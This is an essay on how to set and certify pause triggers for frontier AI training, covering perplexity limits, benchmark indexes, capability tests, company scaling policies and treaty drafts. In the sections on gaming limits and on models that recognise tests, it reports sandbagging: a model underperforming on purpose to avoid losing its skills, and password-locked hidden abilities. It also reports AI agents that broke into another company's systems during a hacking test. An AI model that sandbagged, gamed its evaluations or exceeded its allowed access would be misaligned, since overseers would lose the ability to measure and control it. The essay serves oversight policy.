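*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. *Log-perplexity*, or pretraining loss, measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. For each token, the evaluator takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token and drops the minus sign. Log-perplexity is the average of these values.

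Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, and the model's score is their average, 0.80. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score zero.

In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on the company's own source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists some of the values. The last column converts them into a typical probability (a geometric average), assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

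| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% |
| No model yet | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Companies split text into tokens differently, so their per-token averages can't be compared directly. Suppose a second company's software splits the same line into five tokens, and its model gives the whole line the same 4% probability as the first company's model. The logarithms still add up to 3.22, but dividing by five gives 0.64. Under a limit of 0.70, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue, although their models predict the line equally well.

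Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that a naive comparison of loss per token would therefore put Anthropic much closer to any shared limit. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment isn't hard, and they seem to be right, because loss can be measured per character instead. If two models each have a total loss of 3.2 on a 20-character line of text, both have a loss of 0.16 per character, however many tokens they use.

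The companies would also have to use the same text, because a model that predicts one kind of text well may not predict others well. For this reason, Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) helped build a benchmark covering 546 kinds of English and code. A single joint project could avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the text and the software that splits it into tokens fixed.

### The proposal for common limits

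Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures to start a discussion about limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that companies should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, and would then set the next one. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current monitoring method, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

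Compared with the dam clause, this proposal has an indicator and the outline of a release condition, but no certifier and no threshold. Pachocki named a window of 0.68 to 0.70, not as a limit but as the range where he expects further "transformative capabilities", and he says he doesn't know what they will be. He is worried because when OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027.

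The window may not be far away. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a calculation for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

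I would not rely on either number. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a less alarming explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the fast part of the curve reflects a company catching up and may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape was partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but notes that the test text was small and that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a different way of splitting text into tokens after GPT-4.

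A threshold set at a level of loss would not depend on who is right about the speed, but the dispute affects how much time a council has to agree on a threshold.

### Same loss, different abilities

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and describing three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. He calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving as they want.

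Faisal's main evidence comes from four OpenAI models. The table lists their losses and their scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, both as he reports them, alongside their scores on the public version from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index (error range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
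| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. This result doesn't depend on Anthropic's unpublished tests, because the public scores agree closely with Anthropic's and the error ranges for the two models don't overlap. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also scored differently, at 130, 133 and 140, despite nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the minimum it can do but not the maximum.

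Pachocki had listed this weakness himself, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, the lack of any link to specific tasks, and the fact that nobody knows how low loss can go. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a January 2026 paper that KIberblick attributes to Google DeepMind researchers, proves that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. The o3 comparison is a more serious problem for a trigger than this theoretical result, because it concerns models that people actually used.

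The second drawback Kaplan raises is that companies could easily game the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report.

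### Failing on purpose, and progress in storage

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because the logarithm of a zero probability is infinite.

An auditor would notice a missing letter but might not notice a subtler change. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.68 is altered to give odds of one in a million to five of every thousand tokens, chosen from those it would otherwise have predicted almost perfectly. Each of the five adds about 13.8 to the total loss, so the average loss per token rises by 0.07, to 0.75. That increase is enough to hide more than five months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace.

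Larsen and colleagues would therefore have technical auditors read the training methods and data, and retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. They admit that some cases would be unclear, such as when a company switches to predicting several tokens at once for its own reasons. They also warn of an *overhang*, in which researchers keep finding better training methods that nobody may use on a frontier model while a limit holds. If the limit is relaxed or broken, or someone steals the methods, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend.

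They still favour the limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, because a delay is worth having unless the later jump does more harm than the delay did good. But they think existing pretrained models may be strong enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, is more critical. He would limit computing power instead, and says nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

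I think Larsen and colleagues are right about a limit checked by auditors, and that the overhang is a reason to make the pause broader. If a pause stops the chips but lets research on training methods continue, some of the progress it was meant to delay will build up and take effect once the chips are running again.

### One score from many tests

A benchmark index scores the finished model, so it captures what loss leaves out. For its index, Epoch assumes that a model's score on each benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's ability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. On an invented benchmark of difficulty 140, a model with an ability of 130 might get 27%, one at 150 would get 73% and one at 180 would get 98%. Going from 180 to 190 would add only one more percentage point, so a benchmark that models have nearly mastered is a poor measure of how far their ability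 exceeds its difficulty.

AI models quickly approach the highest score a benchmark allows. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without having seen the answer key, and companies have stopped reporting their results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

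Epoch's estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, the highest-scoring model of late 2025, was 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the threshold had been 156, the certifier could not have told whether the model had crossed it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that the scale also depends on modelling choices, much as an IQ scale does. This matters less for a trigger, because the index only has to rank models correctly near the threshold. A ten-point difference need not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

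A trigger based on the rate of progress would depend heavily on how that rate is measured. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that progress on Anthropic's index sped up by 1.86 times or 4.28 times, depending on which of two consecutive models is treated as the turning point. OpenAI's loss curve bends sharply in early 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR found no matching bend in either Epoch's index or METR's own. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which affects their scores on the indexes but not their loss.

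METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found the doubling time robust, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. KIberblick gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, so an error that size would cause a fixed threshold to be reached more than four months early or late. A council could avoid much of this error by setting the threshold relative to a model it has already measured on the same tasks, such as "twice the horizon of last year's model". Even then, the same multiple can be harder to achieve at longer horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much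 easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### What a failed test leaves open

Dangerous-capability tests come closest to measuring what governments worry about. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices try to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate. Many developers have named dangerous capabilities in advance and tied them to decisions about training or release.

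A success in such a test is strong evidence that a model has a capability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, even if everyone is honest. If a model fails a task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Even if the rate is 1%, someone who can try a thousand times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, is almost certain to succeed.

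Results also depend on how hard the evaluators try, so Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for low and high "elicitation", meaning the effort put into better prompts, tools and supporting software. Companies now want high scores on most benchmarks, but if a high score would stop a project, the people running the tests would have a reason to put in less effort.

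Developers' safety policies rely heavily on the weak kind of result. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how companies justify releasing a model partly by citing an upper limit on its risk. When a model passes every available test, they no longer have such a limit to cite.

### Models that recognize a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed models a thousand transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, told the two kinds apart far better than chance, though not as well as people did. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls.

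A model that recognizes a test may also underperform on it. Apollo Research tested for this in 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before an arithmetic test, the model read a document containing what was in effect a trigger clause, under which any model scoring above 50% would have its arithmetic skills removed. It scored 34%, compared with 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well.

Retraining is a partial remedy for models that hide their abilities. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then found that retraining on a few good examples was often enough to bring the ability back. But somebody has to supply those examples, which is difficult for tasks that no evaluator can do or would want to demonstrate.

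A model has much less opportunity to distort measurements of compute and pretraining loss than to distort test results. The count of operations comes from the chips' records, and evaluators measure loss before reinforcement learning, using the probabilities the model assigns to existing text. A developer can still distort both measurements. The best argument for keeping loss in a combined rule, despite Kaplan's objections, is that its errors have different causes from those of tests.

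### A combined rule

Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, uses three measurements: a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside each company would verify them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

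These are sensible things to watch, but the estimate of AI's contribution to research requires too much interpretation to serve as an automatic trigger. Outsiders may also be unable to see the evidence behind it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A government project could at least give its certifier the right to report a yes-or-no finding that nobody may redact.

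For a joint project, a combined rule might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

> The engineers save a checkpoint and pause the run for seven days if training compute reaches twice that of the last reviewed model, if loss on a sealed text falls 0.03 below that model's, or if any version passes an agreed dangerous-capability test. If outside evaluators then find a dangerous ability, the pause extends to 90 days. If the benchmark index or AI's share of the research rises, the certifier must carry out a review, but the run continues.

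At OpenAI's 2026 pace, the loss condition alone would trigger a pause about every ten weeks. If a pause costs C and prevents a net loss of L, it is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds C / (C + L). On the earlier figures, a week of idle chips costs $42 million and a 90-day pause costs $540 million. If the net loss prevented is $1 billion, the probability of danger must exceed 4% to justify the one-week pause and 35% to justify the 90-day pause.

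Suppose that 2% of the models checked are dangerous, and that each of the three automatic conditions fires for 60% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. If their errors are independent, at least one condition fires for 94% of the dangerous models and 27% of the safe ones. A model that sets off an alarm therefore has a 6.6% chance of being dangerous, which is enough to justify the one-week pause but not the 90-day one. If the outside evaluators flag 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, a positive finding raises that chance to 56%, which justifies the longer pause.

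If they find nothing, the probability falls to about 0.7%, but only if the model performed as well as it could. When there are signs that the model recognized the tests, the rule should treat a clean result as inconclusive and keep the run stopped while the evaluators retrain the model and test it again. If the loss on the sealed text stays high, an auditor should check whether the model deliberately worsened its predictions before anyone accepts the result.

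## What did AI companies do when they reached their own thresholds?

AI developers have tied promises to capability thresholds since 2023, and since 2025 their models have reached several of those thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI responded mostly by adding safeguards, and OpenAI also delayed a release. OpenAI has also paused some training, but mainly because its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

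### Promises from 2023 to Seoul

An *if-then commitment* is a developer's promise to take a specified measure if a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 on such commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic also committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left these safeguards largely undefined for the higher levels because it did not yet know what such models would need.

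OpenAI published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the leading American developers and China's Zhipu.ai, together promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, particularly praised the commitment to halt.

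The law firm Freshfields points out that each company would decide for itself which risks were intolerable. The companies agreed to consult governments about the thresholds and to publish them before the next summit, in early 2025. They did not appoint a certifier or agree on a penalty. Governments could have set thresholds that companies could not change. According to the UK government, 27 of them agreed in Seoul to work on shared thresholds, but they committed only to developing proposals.

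### Thresholds reached since 2025

In every case below, the company itself certified the result.

| Date | Company and indicator | Finding | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, tests of help with biological and chemical weapons | Threshold not ruled out | Stricter safeguards |
| June 2025 | OpenAI, biological capability | Close to "High" | Stronger safeguards, more testing |
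| February 2026 | OpenAI, hacking ability | Treated as "High" | Safeguards, which OpenAI strengthened with each later release |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, hacking tests and expert assessments of Astra | "Critical" not ruled out | Pause of internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, further tests of Astra | "Critical" reached | Release two days later, with added safeguards |
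| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, rate of progress and forecasts | Threshold met | A promise of further reports |

Anthropic's models passed most of the biological risk tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

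Anthropic therefore acted without proof that its models had crossed the threshold. It introduced software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and says the cost was reasonable. By the earlier formula, weak evidence is enough to justify such a precaution. The uncertainty did more harm to Anthropic's other aim, using the threshold to persuade governments and competitors to act, because a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous cannot make a strong case to others.

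OpenAI's case involved a much more capable model, Astra. The company's "Critical" threshold for hacking covers a model that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had these abilities, and said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and set up software to monitor the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions.

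Further tests settled the question, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In another test, run by experts, it worked out how to take over a computer whose user opened a single file in a well-protected browser.

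OpenAI released the model to the public on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after its first warning. The company initially limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests more often. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI itself judged whether that was enough, which depends on how much harm the other 8.5% could do.

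### Has a threshold ever stopped training?

The closest case is OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026, though a threshold did not trigger it. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it made its computers more secure. It held back certain larger runs for future Astra versions longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

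The large run was already on hold when the "Critical" warning came on 7 August. The work that OpenAI suspended that day may have included training, so the threshold may have prolonged or widened the pause. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported stopping all training of a model because the model reached a threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework seemed to require more. It called for a halt to further development at the "Critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. This is a trigger with a release condition, but OpenAI wrote the safeguards and decided whether it had met them, so it controlled how long any halt would last. In August 2026 it paused only the work that fell short of its new security rules. That may have been a sensible way to apply the clause, but nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether it was.

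The break-in was a clearer indicator than a capability threshold because nobody could dispute that it had happened. But a trigger based on incidents cannot prevent the first incident.

### How the promises changed

Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from the third version of its policy, published on 24 February 2026. It said that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that some safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. On the last point, it cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft by the most capable states, which described its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

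Anthropic's other reason was competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member welcomed the end of "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

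Anthropic now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, and outsiders must review the report in certain circumstances.

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded safety promises from any AI company were worthless. Kydland and Prescott's argument supports the critics, because a commitment is meant to hold when keeping it becomes difficult. In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly, before its models reached the higher levels. It had also hoped in 2023 that other companies and governments would accept similar limits,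 but they had not done so to the extent it expected.

Anthropic could have dealt with this possibility in the original text. The naval powers did so in 1936, when they agreed that their limit on guns would rise if Japan stayed out. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its announcements about Astra.

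Such a clause is more honest than a promise the company would abandon under pressure. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor's safeguards were comparable, whereas everyone could see whether Japan had accepted the gun limit. If every developer had the same clause, one careless release could also give all the others a reason to relax their rules.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, which gives their promises some legal force. They can still change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic says it addresses such requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

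### A factor of 1.97

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress in AI development. One is for the company to have a model that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" twice the progress it would make without significant help from AI, with AI plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the increase. For example, if a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year, a rise of 20 points a year would meet the threshold, unless the extra progress came mainly from buying more chips or hiring more people.

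In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible.

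METR read both versions and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July.

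METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2. But people who read only the public report could not tell how close the company was to the threshold, and a warning threshold is useful to outsiders only if they know when a company is near it.

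In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR criticized the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

### Meeting a threshold by forecast

METR then spent 11 weeks examining how fast Anthropic's research was moving. It reviewed data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. Including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4 times. METR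 tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The day after METR published its findings, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in a prospectus for selling its shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the third version it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or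 on its policy page. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, which may have encouraged Anthropic to be more exact there than in its risk report.

Certifying based on a forecast avoids the main weakness of the American bank trigger, which often fired after the losses had happened. But it gives outsiders even less to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and forecasts were among the evidence it had stopped METR from publishing.

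Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would report further, but did not announce a pause. Its policy for this stage includes keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks on whether its models behave as intended. These measures closely resemble goals the company already published in February, so it is hard to see what meeting the threshold added. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that pausing would conflict with the company's business plan, which depends on AI improving AI.

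Outside reviewers have gained some independence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, though it did not remove anything. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether the missing evidence affected its findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could help other developers go faster.

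### One party in every role

Each company wrote its own trigger, certified whether it had been met and could override the response. The companies' record of acknowledging that they had reached a threshold is mixed. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 acted when they were still unsure whether they had reached one, and Anthropic declared its November threshold met based on a forecast. The August risk report is the clearest example of a company playing down how close it was to a threshold.

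The companies could be candid because a declaration committed them to little. They could add safeguards within weeks and then release the model. A long pause would have been more burdensome, and Anthropic removed it from its policy before any model had triggered it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as over the line even when it is technically below. If he is right, crossing a threshold prompts a company to decide what to do, but the decision depends on how dangerous the company thinks the model is.

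None of this tests a trigger that governments have agreed with each other. Anthropic's strongest reason for dropping its pause was that competitors would not stop. Members of a joint agreement would all stop together, but they would still have to worry about developers outside it, as the naval powers worried about Japan. A government also usually cannot rewrite a treaty by itself, the way Anthropic rewrote its policy.

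Fixing a trigger's wording would not remove the pressure to avoid a burdensome response. When European officials wanted to spare France in 2015, they could not easily change the fiscal rules, so they found the evidence of a breach inconclusive. Governments that could not rewrite an AI trigger would have a similar reason to pressure whoever certifies that it has been met.

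## Could a joint AI project pause without a council vote?

Governments training a model together could pause the run without a vote if they had agreed beforehand on a threshold and on who would certify that it had been crossed. Researchers have drafted agreements of roughly this kind since 2023, and most give more detail on how a pause would start than on how it would end.

### Laboratories above a computing threshold

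Some of these proposals would move the most powerful training into one international laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews three of them. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory train models with more than 10²³ operations, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ operations for a Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.) Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues base their limits on levels of risk rather than amounts of computation. Their joint laboratory would take over above a "tolerable" level, and all work would stop above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed.

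The lower thresholds only determine who may train a model. Stopping the laboratory itself requires an upper limit, and a fixed number is a crude one. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach 10²⁴ operations in seven hours and Bilge's ceiling in about a week. Meta's largest Llama 3 model passed that ceiling in 2024, so a joint project that wants to work at the frontier needs a pause that can be lifted.

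### Treaties that could stop a run

Scholefield and colleagues also propose a *Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. Government bodies called AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and audit every model above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty does not exempt international laboratories, so a joint project would have to satisfy outside auditors, though some of them would probably work for the project's own members.

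Researchers disagree about whether a pause should require evidence that a model is dangerous or developers should have to prove it safe. Righetti, whose work the review describes, wants tests that would persuade policymakers to accept a pause, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe. A joint project could combine these approaches by letting a run continue until the model fails a test, then requiring evidence of safety before the run restarts.

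The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A technical body would monitor approved runs. If it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it could order a pause until it considered the run safe.

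Such a pause doesn't require a vote, but an Executive Council governs the technical body, and each council member can veto its decisions. The only members at first are the United States and China. On a plain reading, either country could cancel a pause, even one that applies to its own run.

The technical body's Director-General may also change the computing limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it, so either government can end a tighter limit by withholding approval.

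Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computing power instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) also bases its "Compute Pause Button" on computing power, because tests cannot detect dangers that nobody has thought of. Under this proposal, chips could shut down automatically when a cluster exceeds its limit. Capability tests would play a secondary role. If they showed that a model had reached a given capability level with less computation than earlier models had needed, experts would know to lower the limit.

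| Proposal | What starts a pause | Who certifies it | Who can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | An audit that finds unacceptable risk | Government safety institutes | The same institutes, by implication |
| MIRI's draft (Scher and colleagues) | Worrying behaviour in a monitored run, or a run above the cap | Technical body | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
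| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | A run that reaches the computing limit | The hardware, or auditors | Regulators who raise the limit, with expert advice |

### How limits on AI might end

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that drafters have paid little attention to exits. Of the eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements he compares, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, none specifies what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit terms mainly cover how a dissatisfied state can leave.

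Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but scores low on accuracy because the danger may not have passed by then. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness scores high on accuracy but is harder to verify. A period without AI incidents is easy to check, though people who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. Companies that wanted the limit lifted would work to satisfy the wording of any condition, whether or not the danger had fallen.

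He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would need the signatories' approval. Without it, the signatories could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time the fastest large AI data centre took to build, so the other members could react before an outsider with a new data centre overtook them. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, according to its *Summary*, during which the others may make sure that the departing state can't build superintelligence.

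Under Finke's plan, the limits seem to lapse if the signatories cannot agree to keep them. For a single run that has just failed a safety test, it makes more sense to keep the chips off until enough members agree to restart them.

### Calls to slow down, and talks with China

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. They argued that companies were close to fully automating this research and that doing so would pose serious risks. They wanted governments to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

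*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a research group, describes four ways for the United States to slow frontier AI development. The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which could be a rule that companies use all their chips to run existing models for customers. Another option would reserve perhaps 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety work. A third would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

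Their ideal is a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. They concede that this depends on subjective judgement and is easier for a malicious or incompetent government to misuse. The earlier options are cruder but easier to check, since an auditor can count chips.

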